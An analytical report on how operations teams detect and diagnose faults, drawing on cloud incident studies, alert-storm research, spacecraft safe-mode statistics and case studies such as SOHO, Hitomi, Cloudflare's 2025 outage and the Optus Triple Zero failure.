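Slow diagnosis accounted for a minority of the explained delays in the Teams archive. According to Satarin's breakdown of 152 incidents, 42 had no particular delay, 42 had no clear explanation, and 68 had a stated reason. In 46 of those 68, engineers already knew the root cause but lost time to poor documentation, slow deployment or manual work. Another 11 were waiting for somebody outside the team, and the remaining 11 had a root cause that was complex to find.

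Diagnostic software could therefore have addressed the stated reason for delay in about 7% of all the incidents, or 35% if every unclear case was also a problem of diagnosis. But the breakdown counts incidents, and one difficult diagnosis can take longer than ten slow deployments. It also has no separate category for wrong diagnoses, so it gives no estimate of how many hours they added. Microsoft's own summary of the study, *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, attributes 30% of "the mitigation delay" to manual steps, but the 30% in Satarin's breakdown is a share of incidents, not of time.

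Engineers can often end an incident without a full diagnosis. Bugs in code or settings caused about 40% of the Teams incidents, yet engineers ended 79% of all incidents without correcting either. The most common remedy was a rollback (22%), which requires knowing only that a recent change caused the incident.

A full diagnosis matters more when an incident has no precedent. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), which introduced Microsoft's RCACopilot, found that 163 of 653 incidents (25%) had a root-cause category not seen before. Engineers had no troubleshooting guide for these incidents and could waste time looking for one. An agent that relies on playbooks or similar past incidents would have the same difficulty.

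### How the records are made

An archive contains only incidents that somebody noticed. If monitors caught 80 faults, customers reported 20 and nobody noticed another 50, the archive would show that monitors caught 80% of faults, when they actually caught 53%. The unnoticed faults may have done little harm, but some could be slow leaks or wrong results that customers never traced to the service.

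Researchers narrow the archive further. The Teams study dropped about 35% of incidents because their post-incident reports were incomplete. Ganatra and colleagues kept only repairs with a post-incident report and finished code changes, so their data leaves out any gap that a team recorded but never fixed.

The root causes in these records are the judgements of engineers, who write some of their notes while still trying to restore the service. When two researchers at Microsoft independently sorted a sample of repairs, their agreement scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This shows that they read the records in the same way, but the engineers may still have identified the wrong cause.

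Even from complete reports, the researchers could not tell what lesson the team had learned in 38% of the Teams incidents. Some of the study's more specific findings also rest on very few cases. For example, it attributes 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not detect to failures in other services, which is three incidents out of seven.

Public reports are an even poorer source. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) searched ten published lists of incidents for 15 that could be analysed. It found that companies often explain the cause and the repair to reassure customers, but omit how they detected and investigated the problem.

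### Alert storms

An alert is a message sent to an on-call engineer about an anomaly. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) analysed over four million alerts that Huawei Cloud's monitors sent in two years, and surveyed 18 of its on-call engineers. The paper defines an alert storm as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour. Storms happened every week or even every day.

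One alert storm lasted from seven in the morning until noon and produced 2,751 alerts, about 550 an hour. Huawei's engineers estimated that a team could handle at most 200 an hour. About 30% of the alerts were the same lowest-level warning, which concerned the number of processes in a program that distributes traffic. Without that warning, the rate would still have been about 385 an hour.

Only 200 rules produced all 2,751 alerts. If the software had shown each rule once, with a count, engineers would have seen an average of 40 new entries an hour. But one rule can cover many components, so a merged entry might hide a second fault. The study does not report how many of the alerts needed action. Ganatra and colleagues tried to measure this at Microsoft by counting an alarm as false if nobody investigated it. By that definition, most services had few false alarms, but at a few services engineers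 ignored at least 90% of the reports from more than half of the monitors. However, the definition counts a real warning as false if a tired engineer ignored it.

The Huawei study identified six recurring faults in alerts:

| Fault | Example | Engineers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear name | "Instance x is abnormal" | All 18 said it affects diagnosis |
| Misleading severity | A minor problem marked as critical | 16 said it affects diagnosis |
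| Unsuitable or outdated rule | High processor use that customers never notice | 13 said the effect is high |
| Brief or flickering alert | An alert that clears itself and returns | 17 said it affects diagnosis |
| Repeating alert | The same warning for several hours | 17 said it affects diagnosis |
| Cascading alerts | One fault sets off alerts in many services | All 18 said it affects diagnosis |

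In a simplified example of cascading alerts, similar to the web shop with the full disk, a storage service ran out of space, and two minutes later the database that depended on it could not save changes. The storage alert was marked "major" and the database alerts "critical", so an engineer who began with the most severe alert would have investigated a symptom first.

*SkyNet* (2025), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, describes a much larger alert storm at Alibaba Cloud. Half the cables connecting a data centre to the internet failed, setting off more than 10,000 alerts within minutes. Alibaba's operators can diagnose a failure quickly if it triggers no more than about 20 alerts. Here they first blamed individual network devices and isolated them, which did not help, and then suspected that the remaining cables were damaged. The real problem was congestion, and recovery took several hours. A monitor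 had reported the congestion at the start, but its alert was lost among the others.

Alibaba then built software that groups alerts by time and place and counts each type only once. Its developers report that it missed no failures in a year and a half. They are less clear about how much time it saved. In one place they write that average repair time for severe failures fell by 80%, and in another that repairs became faster for over 80% of failures.

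### Fatigue and trust

In the Huawei survey, 17 of the 18 engineers said that alert storms greatly fatigued them. The group was small and came from one company, and the survey covered problems that experienced engineers there had already helped to identify. It did not measure whether tired engineers missed more faults.

Only four of the 18 engineers found the written procedures for handling alerts helpful. The other 14, including all ten with more than three years' experience, found them of limited help. The experienced engineers may already know what the procedures contain and deal with harder problems that the procedures do not cover. An agent that follows the same procedures might therefore help a new engineer more than an experienced one.

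Microsoft researchers tested how well language models could diagnose more than 40,000 past incidents from their titles and summaries alone. They also interviewed engineers who had been responsible for some of the incidents to get their views on the diagnoses. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 70% rated the suggestions at least three out of five for usefulness during live work. Three is the middle of the scale, so this group includes engineers who were indifferent. The model was GPT-3.5, which, unlike current agents, could not query telemetry.

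These ratings do not show whether engineers can recognise a wrong diagnosis. The people interviewed probably already knew the real cause, whereas an engineer in the middle of an outage does not. An engineer who accepts every suggestion could also give the same rating as one who checks each carefully. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to show engineers an unlabelled mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, then count how many wrong ones they accepted and how many right ones they rejected. They could also vary how confident the wording was. Neither the Huawei survey nor Microsoft's interviews included such a test.

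Alibaba's engineers decided against using a language model as their main tool for severe network failures, partly because a wrong diagnosis could mislead operators and force them to start again. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to human diagnoses too. In the cable failure, the operators lost time to two wrong diagnoses of their own.

### Days lost to safe mode

Researchers led by Imken at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory compiled the closest spacecraft equivalent to a cloud incident archive. Their database covers 240 entries into safe mode from 21 interplanetary missions, starting with Galileo, launched in 1989. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) fitted curves to the time between these events and the time to recover.

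The curves combine two Weibull distributions, which engineers often use to model the time until a failure. In the combined curve, the chance that the wait is longer than t is

R(t) = w × exp(−(t/θ₁)^β₁) + (1 − w) × exp(−(t/θ₂)^β₂)

Here w is the weight of the first part, each θ sets the length of the typical wait, and each β sets the shape. The mean of each part is θ × Γ(1 + 1/β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Pujari's figures give these means:

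| | Weight | θ | β | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between entries, first part | 0.528 | 434 days | 1.35 | 398 days |
| Time between entries, second part | 0.472 | 80 days | 1.08 | 77 days |
| Recovery, first part | 0.409 | 148 hours | 1.15 | 141 hours |
| Recovery, second part | 0.591 | 48 hours | 1.53 | 43 hours |

The average time between safe-mode entries is therefore 0.528 × 398 + 0.472 × 77, or about 247 days, and the average recovery takes 0.409 × 141 + 0.591 × 43, or about 83 hours. At these averages, a spacecraft enters safe mode 365 / 247, or about 1.5 times a year, and loses roughly 123 hours (five days) a year, or more than 25 days over a five-year mission.

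Recovery times vary widely around the average. On the same curves, half of all recoveries take less than about 51 hours, but about one in eight takes more than a week. The chance of entering safe mode within 200 days is 60%. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) gives the same figure, but the figure comes from the same database, so it is not independent confirmation. For a spacecraft with electric engines, which may have to run for months, losing a few days of thrust at the wrong time can matter more than the total lost over a year.

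Five days a year is a rough estimate of lost observing time. It assumes that the spacecraft would otherwise have been observing all the time, which overstates the loss for a mission still travelling to its destination. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) also note that some recovery times are poorly documented, and they assume that one safe mode does not lead to another. The database sorts entries by cause, such as hardware, software or operations, so it does not show how many were false alarms in a healthy spacecraft.

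Better diagnosis could save only some of those days, because recovery time includes the wait for the next contact with Earth, the correction and signal travel time as well as the investigation. If the investigation took half of the 83 hours and diagnostic software halved that, the mission would gain about 21 hours per safe mode, or 31 hours a year. Four false alarms a year from the same software would cancel the gain if each led controllers to stop observations for eight hours.

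## Case reports of missed faults, false alarms and wrong diagnoses

Official investigators or operators have published enough detail about some accidents to trace an error from the first telemetry to the final damage. In the cases below, fixed rules, automated tests and built-in safety software raised the alarms, and people drew most of the wrong conclusions. Investigators and operators did not blame a machine-learning health monitor in any of these cases. The cases can therefore show the damage an error can cause, but not how often learned monitors make errors. The sample is also biased, because agencies investigate losses and seldom publish anything when an engineer catches the same mistake in time.

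### Health checks that removed working servers

A load balancer spreads requests over many servers. It regularly sends each server a test request, called a health check, and stops sending requests to any server that fails. A failed health check is therefore an alarm that a program acts on without human approval.

On 20 October 2025, AWS was recovering from a fault that had begun the night before in the address records of a database service in northern Virginia. According to the company's summary, its health-check system brought new machines into service before their network settings had fully spread. Some checks then failed on healthy servers, which dropped out of use until the next check succeeded and the load balancer put them back. This happened repeatedly, which overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results. The delays made other software move traffic away from whole groups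 of data centres, and customers got connection errors if the remaining servers could not carry the load.

The errors began at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time, and AWS's monitoring detected them at 6:52. For about four hours, false alarms triggered the automatic removal of working servers. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, which brought the healthy servers back into use. AWS does not separate the harm caused by the false alarms from the harm caused by the wider outage.

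The health checks were already raising too many alarms, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. The software needed a way to test whether so many simultaneous failures were plausible. Suppose each of ten servers has a 1% chance of being down, independently of the others. The chance that five or more are down together is about 1 in 40 million, so a shared cause, such as a broken checker, is far more likely. AWS planned a simpler safeguard, a limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove.

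### A safe mode without a fault

ESA and NASA launched the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) in 1995 to study the Sun. On the evening of 24 June 1998, the spacecraft entered safe mode although nothing on board had failed. Within six hours, its controllers had lost contact with it. The joint investigation board concluded that errors on the ground caused the whole accident (NASA/ESA, 1998).

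SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, the rotation around its Sun-pointing axis. Gyro A was used to control roll in safe mode, Gyro B to detect excessive roll, and Gyro C to supply the main computer. To save observing time, the team had compressed a gyroscope calibration and an adjustment of the spacecraft's wheels into one continuous sequence, which nobody had flown before. Two of the stored command procedures contained mistakes. One switched off Gyro A to reduce wear, but lacked the command that would let the computer restart it in an emergency. The other left Gyro B on a sensitive setting, so it reported 20 times the actual roll rate. At 7:16 pm Eastern time, Gyro B's false reading triggered safe mode.

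The controllers found the wrong setting on Gyro B and corrected it. They didn't notice that Gyro A was off.

| Eastern time | What happened on SOHO | What the controllers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:16 | Gyro B's wrong setting triggered safe mode | Corrected the setting |
| 22:20 | The computer began to steer by the stopped Gyro A | Continued the recovery |
| 22:34 | Thrusters started to spin the spacecraft | – |
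| 22:35 | Gyro B correctly detected the spin and triggered safe mode again | Concluded that Gyro B was faulty |
| 23:53 | The spacecraft was still rolling | Switched off Gyro B |
| 00:38 | SOHO pointed too far from the Sun and entered safe mode a third time | – |
| 00:43 | Telemetry stopped | Lost contact |

The spin came from a very small error. Every gyroscope shows a slight rotation even at rest, so the computer subtracts a known drift, which for Gyro A was about 0.00016 degrees a second. The stopped gyroscope read exactly zero, so subtracting the drift produced a false roll rate. In 15 minutes this added up to a false roll of about 0.15 degrees, and the thrusters fired to cancel it. Gyro A kept reading zero however fast the spacecraft turned, so the computer kept firing the thrusters.

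### The gyroscope that was right

After the second safe mode, Gyro A showed the controllers no roll and Gyro B showed a varying one. The mission manager and an engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer decided that Gyro B was at fault, perhaps because it had caused the false alarm three hours earlier. When they switched it off, they also disabled the automatic protection against a fast roll.

The team had other evidence that could have settled the question. The thrusters were firing and the Sun sensor's readings were changing, both of which were inconsistent with a spacecraft that was not rolling. SOHO had also stored its last three sets of telemetry from before each safe mode, and these showed that Gyro A was not spinning. Under their written script, the team were supposed to check the stored telemetry before starting a recovery. But the old control centre could not display it conveniently,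 a defect reported in 1994 and still not fixed. The team had been working in a new control centre that could display it when the trouble started, but they moved back to the old one four minutes after the first safe mode.

SOHO could survive in safe mode for at least 48 hours, so the controllers had time to investigate. NASA/ESA blame the controllers' haste partly on a schedule with no spare time and partly on earlier false alarms. Ground software had also triggered the two previous safe modes, and a hurried recovery from one had led straight to the next. SOHO had come through both unharmed, which gave the team false confidence. The controllers responded each time but treated safe mode as an interruption to get past, a form of distrust more dangerous than ignoring an alarm.

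Engineers took about three months to recover SOHO. All its instruments were working again by December 1998, according to NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998). But the spacecraft no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, which made any future emergency riskier.

NASA/ESA write that the controllers could have prevented the SOHO accident at any time in those five hours by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. A fixed rule that raised an alarm whenever the spacecraft was in safe mode with Gyro A off would have been enough. A learned monitor might well have done worse. The team kept Gyro A off between manoeuvres, so a monitor trained on SOHO's archive would have treated a stopped Gyro A as normal. SOHO had been in safe mode only four times before, so the monitor would have had few examples from which to learn that the same reading is dangerous in that mode.

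A model-based program like Livingstone would have had a better chance, because it tracks commands. If its model had included the gyroscopes' power states, it would have recorded the command to stop Gyro A and predicted that Gyro A would read zero however the spacecraft moved. It would then have had no grounds for diagnosing a fault in Gyro B.

The investigation also found that three of the four regulators that let the batteries supply power had been disconnected for several months without anyone noticing, a fault that a learned monitor might have caught. The disconnections did not cause the loss of control, but they may have shortened how long SOHO could transmit afterwards. NASA/ESA recommended extending automatic monitoring to all telemetry if possible.

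### Software that misread a hot battery

On Mars Global Surveyor, the spacecraft's own software made the wrong diagnoses. NASA lost the orbiter in November 2006, after it had operated for ten years. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to an attempt to remove a harmless difference between two redundant control systems. In September 2005, operators had updated an antenna setting on both systems, but entered it with slightly different precision on each. In June 2006, they tried to make the settings match, but sent the new values to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.

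The damage had no visible effect for five months. On 2 November, a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software diagnosed a jammed panel joint and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight. When the battery overheated, the power software classified the heat as overcharging and cut short the battery's charging on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both probably ran flat within 12 hours.

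Each conclusion was a reasonable explanation of one symptom. A panel that does not move may be jammed, and a hot battery may be overcharged. But the software apparently did not compare these explanations with the alternatives, a wrong limit or sunlight on the battery. To do so, it would have had to combine the battery's temperature with the spacecraft's orientation.

Controllers on Earth had little chance to correct the mistake, because they would have had to diagnose it during a single 13-minute contact. They received numerous alarms about the panel in that time, but the telemetry also showed it turning freely under its backup controller and gave no sign of immediate danger. Two hours later, the antenna was pointing away from Earth and the main receivers detected no signal.

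The operators had an earlier and better opportunity to find the damage. A complete readout of the computer's memory had revealed the original harmless difference, so another readout after the June correction would probably have revealed the damage. Comparing the memory with its intended contents needs no learned model. The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were not thorough enough to catch the errors. The orbiter had cost $154 million, according to CBS News' *NASA*, but it had finished its planned mission long before, so NASA mainly lost the further observations it would have made.

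### An outage that looked like an attack

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic stopped for about three hours, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The failure began in a system that uses machine learning to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a program. The model bases its estimate on traits, or features, listed in a file. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed some database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file normally had about 60 features. The duplicates raised that number above 200, the limit of the software that read the file, and the software crashed.

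The engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files replaced each other. This pattern is unusual for an internal error, so an attack seemed more likely. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too, and some of the team suspected that somebody was attacking both the network and the page.

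The first visible problem was in a storage service called Workers KV, and other engineers tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. This failure was a symptom, because Workers KV depended on the software that kept crashing.

| Stage | Time (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First errors to automated detection | 11:20 or 11:28 to 11:31 | 3 to 11 minutes |
| Detection to confidence about the cause | 11:31 to 13:37 | 126 minutes |
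| Confidence to main repair | 13:37 to 14:30 | 53 minutes |

Cloudflare gives both starting times in different parts of its account. Whichever is used, detection took a small part of the outage and diagnosis took most of it. At 13:05, before they had found the cause, the engineers reduced the harm by routing two services around the failing software. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Diagnostic software seems most likely to have saved time in this case. The crashing program wrote an error message, and the permission change came only 15 to 23 minutes before the first errors, so a tool that searches logs and lists recent changes would have had two good clues. The recoveries might still have misled it, because a database change that causes a fault does not usually stop causing it five minutes later. A person or program had to notice that each failure started when a large file arrived.

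Cloudflare could have prevented the outage with a simple check of each new file against the limit before sending it out. If a file failed the check, the machines could have kept the previous one. The company has since begun to treat its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users. It is also changing its error reporting, because the debugging tools used so much processing power during the outage that they slowed the network.

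The machine-learning model produced false alarms of its own, though it was not monitoring Cloudflare's health and did not cause the crash. Customers on an older version of the software had no crashes, but the model gave every visitor to their websites a score of zero, which marks a likely bot. Websites that blocked likely bots would have turned away many real people. Cloudflare calls the outage its worst since 2019, but does not estimate the cost to its customers.

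### Hitomi's three abnormal contacts

Japan's X-ray observatory Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. Its telemetry had been clearly abnormal for nearly five hours, and nobody had responded. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency JAXA, reconstructs what happened.

Hitomi determined its orientation with gyroscopes, which are fast but drift, and used slower, drift-free star trackers to estimate that drift. After each change of target, the drift estimate started high and normally soon fell. At about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time, a star tracker dropped out just after the estimate had restarted, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software calculated that the satellite was turning when it was still. It used the satellite's internal wheels to counter this, which made the satellite rotate. When the star tracker came back,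 the software rejected its correct reading because it differed from the estimated orientation by more than one degree.

The next table compares the contacts with an estimate of how far the satellite had turned, at 22 degrees an hour.

| Japanese time | Turned by | What telemetry showed |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02 to 03:13 | 0° | Everything normal |
| 05:49 to 06:02 | 36° | Wrong orientation, low power, abnormal temperatures |
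| 07:31 to 07:44 | 74° | Wrong orientation, abnormal temperatures |
| 09:52 to 10:04 | 125° | Wrong orientation, low power, abnormal temperatures, wheels near their limit |

Minutes after the last contact, the wheels reached their limit and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation, but their settings were wrong and they sped it up. At about 10:37 the solar panels and an extended telescope arm broke off.

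### A safeguard left out to avoid false alarms

Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have revealed the rotation. The designers left it out of the automatic fault detection because it measured angles accurately only within 20 degrees of its centre, while normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun. Using it might therefore have triggered an unnecessary safe mode during an ordinary observation, and the project wanted to protect observing time. The fault detection instead used the control software's own estimate of the Sun's direction, so it could not detect an error in that estimate.

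This looks like a poor trade-off under the rule for comparing false alarms with missed faults. Interplanetary spacecraft take about 83 hours on average to recover from safe mode, and a satellite near Earth probably takes less. Hitomi's planned life was three years, or about 26,300 hours. If a missed fault ends the mission at the start and a false alarm loses 83 hours, safe mode is worth entering whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 83 / 26,383, or about 0.3%. The designers could therefore have accepted more than 300 unnecessary safe modes for each loss they prevented. That many interruptions would have left no time for science, but a sensor with a wider view would have avoided most of them.

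Such a sensor would probably have saved the satellite. If Hitomi was facing the Sun when it began to turn, it would have passed a 30-degree limit at about 5:30, before the first abnormal contact. JAXA says it could then have entered a different safe mode, which used the wheels instead of the thrusters and reset the faulty drift estimate.

People on the ground could also have caught the fault. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for when the software stopped using a star tracker's readings. They decided to have operators watch for this instead, but the instructions did not reach the operators clearly enough. After a change of target, the foreign ground stations were used mainly to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody assessed its abnormal orientation during any of the three contacts. A program that compared the power and temperatures with their expected values could have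 raised an alarm at 5:49, leaving two later contacts for sending commands. The team might still have needed longer to find the cause and prepare a safe response.

It is less clear that a learned monitor would have added anything. Hitomi was new and still under test, so there was little normal telemetry to train a monitor on. Its star trackers had behaved abnormally in 19 earlier events, and a monitor trained on data from those weeks might have treated such dropouts as normal. By 5:49 the symptoms were plain enough for simple comparisons to detect.

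A telemetry monitor could not easily have found the second fault, the wrong thruster settings, because they could do no visible harm until the satellite used them in safe mode. An operator had calculated them in late February but did not know that some negative numbers had to be entered as positive ones. Another operator was supposed to test them in a simulator, but the request was unclear and the test did not happen. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* gives the satellite's cost as $273 million. Unlike Mars Global Surveyor, the satellite had barely begun its scientific work.

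### Emergency calls that did not connect

On 18 September 2025, most calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, failed for almost 14 hours in some regions on the Optus mobile network. Of 605 calls, 455 did not connect, and two deaths were related to unconnected calls, according to Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025).

The work that caused the outage began at around 12:30 am, according to a government situation report in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187*. Engineers from Nokia, which helps to run the network, were upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that control which traffic may pass. The first 15 upgrades had succeeded. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the independent review led by Kerry Schott, reports that somebody isolated the sixteenth firewall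 before its upgrade without first redirecting its traffic. Ordinary calls were rerouted automatically, but emergency calls were not.

The fault triggered alerts in both Nokia's and Optus's monitoring during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had caused a false alarm. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the network afterwards did not notice that the share of failed calls was rising. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports that five customers told an Optus call centre they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre did not pass the reports on. The companies took 13 hours to understand the problem, then fixed it within minutes.

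Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total. A monitor that tracked them by region could have caught the fault much sooner. The affected regions made 605 calls in about 14 hours, or about 43 an hour, and lost about 32 of those each hour. If the whole country made 400 calls an hour, a figure invented for illustration, the fault would have cut the national total by 8% and the total for the affected regions by about three-quarters.

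| | Expected calls per hour | Calls connected | Usual random variation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 400 | 368 | ±20 | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Affected regions | 43 | 11 | ±6.6 | 4.9 standard deviations |

A national drop of this size would happen by chance about once every 18 hours, too often to treat each one as an emergency. The regional drop would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance. With fewer calls at night, the signal would have taken longer to appear after midnight, but it should have been clear by morning. A learned monitor given only the national total would have had the same problem as a fixed limit.

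A learned monitor that ignores expected changes during planned work, as the Sentinel-3 software can, might have dismissed these alerts for the same reason Nokia's engineers did. It would be safer to list the particular changes expected, such as a brief loss of the isolated firewall, and raise an alarm about anything else. The list should never include a failed emergency call. A test call from each region after every upgrade would have been a more direct check.

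### How much to blame the engineers

The Schott Review called it astounding that engineers could overlook alerts because of ongoing work, and listed ten mistakes. Surfing Complexity objects that the review judged people with hindsight. Alerts during an upgrade are often ambiguous, and the review did not explore how these looked at the time. It also did not explain why three reviewers had approved a procedure that lacked the rerouting step. The network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, although previous upgrades of that kind had not required it.

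How much a better monitor could have helped depends partly on how often upgrades set off similar alerts that meant nothing. If most upgrades did, the engineers were responding to low precision much as other operators do, and one more alert would probably not have helped. If such alerts were rare, ignoring them was a worse mistake. The published findings do not include how often they occurred. Some of the responsibility also lay outside the control room, because Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions (RNZ, 2025).

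An earlier fix seems to have contributed as well. Because certain phones could not call again after a failed attempt, Optus had cut how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect, from 600 seconds to 10. Other Australian networks allowed 150 to 600 seconds. The review found no other significant difference between how Optus and these networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the longer time.

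In July 2026 the Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties. The penalties could exceed A$250 million, according to *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (Information Age, 2026). *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a later outage blocked 46 emergency calls and that Optus said it had responded immediately.

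### Disruption in hospitals

The effect of outages on hospitals is rarely measured. One exception is the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for software that detects attacks on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive a fix, so people had to repair them by hand.

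Researchers led by the University of California San Diego had been scanning the internet connections of American hospitals, which let them compare that day with normal operation. In a 2025 article in JAMA Network Open, they reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). They counted 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, such as access to health records and medical images. They could not identify the purpose of more than half of the services, so the number directly related to patient care may be higher.

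The scans did not show whether any patient came to harm. A hospital that loses a records system can often fall back on paper, but this causes delays and makes mistakes more likely. CrowdStrike disputed the study, because the researchers had not verified that each affected network used its software, and Microsoft had a separate cloud outage at about the same time. Disruption rose sharply that day, so CrowdStrike's update probably caused much of it, but the count of 759 hospitals probably includes some whose problems had other causes.

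Better monitoring of the hospitals' computers could have done little, since staff could see at once that they had crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of computers first and watched for crashes, it might have stopped the rollout after about 85,000 computers had crashed instead of 8.5 million.
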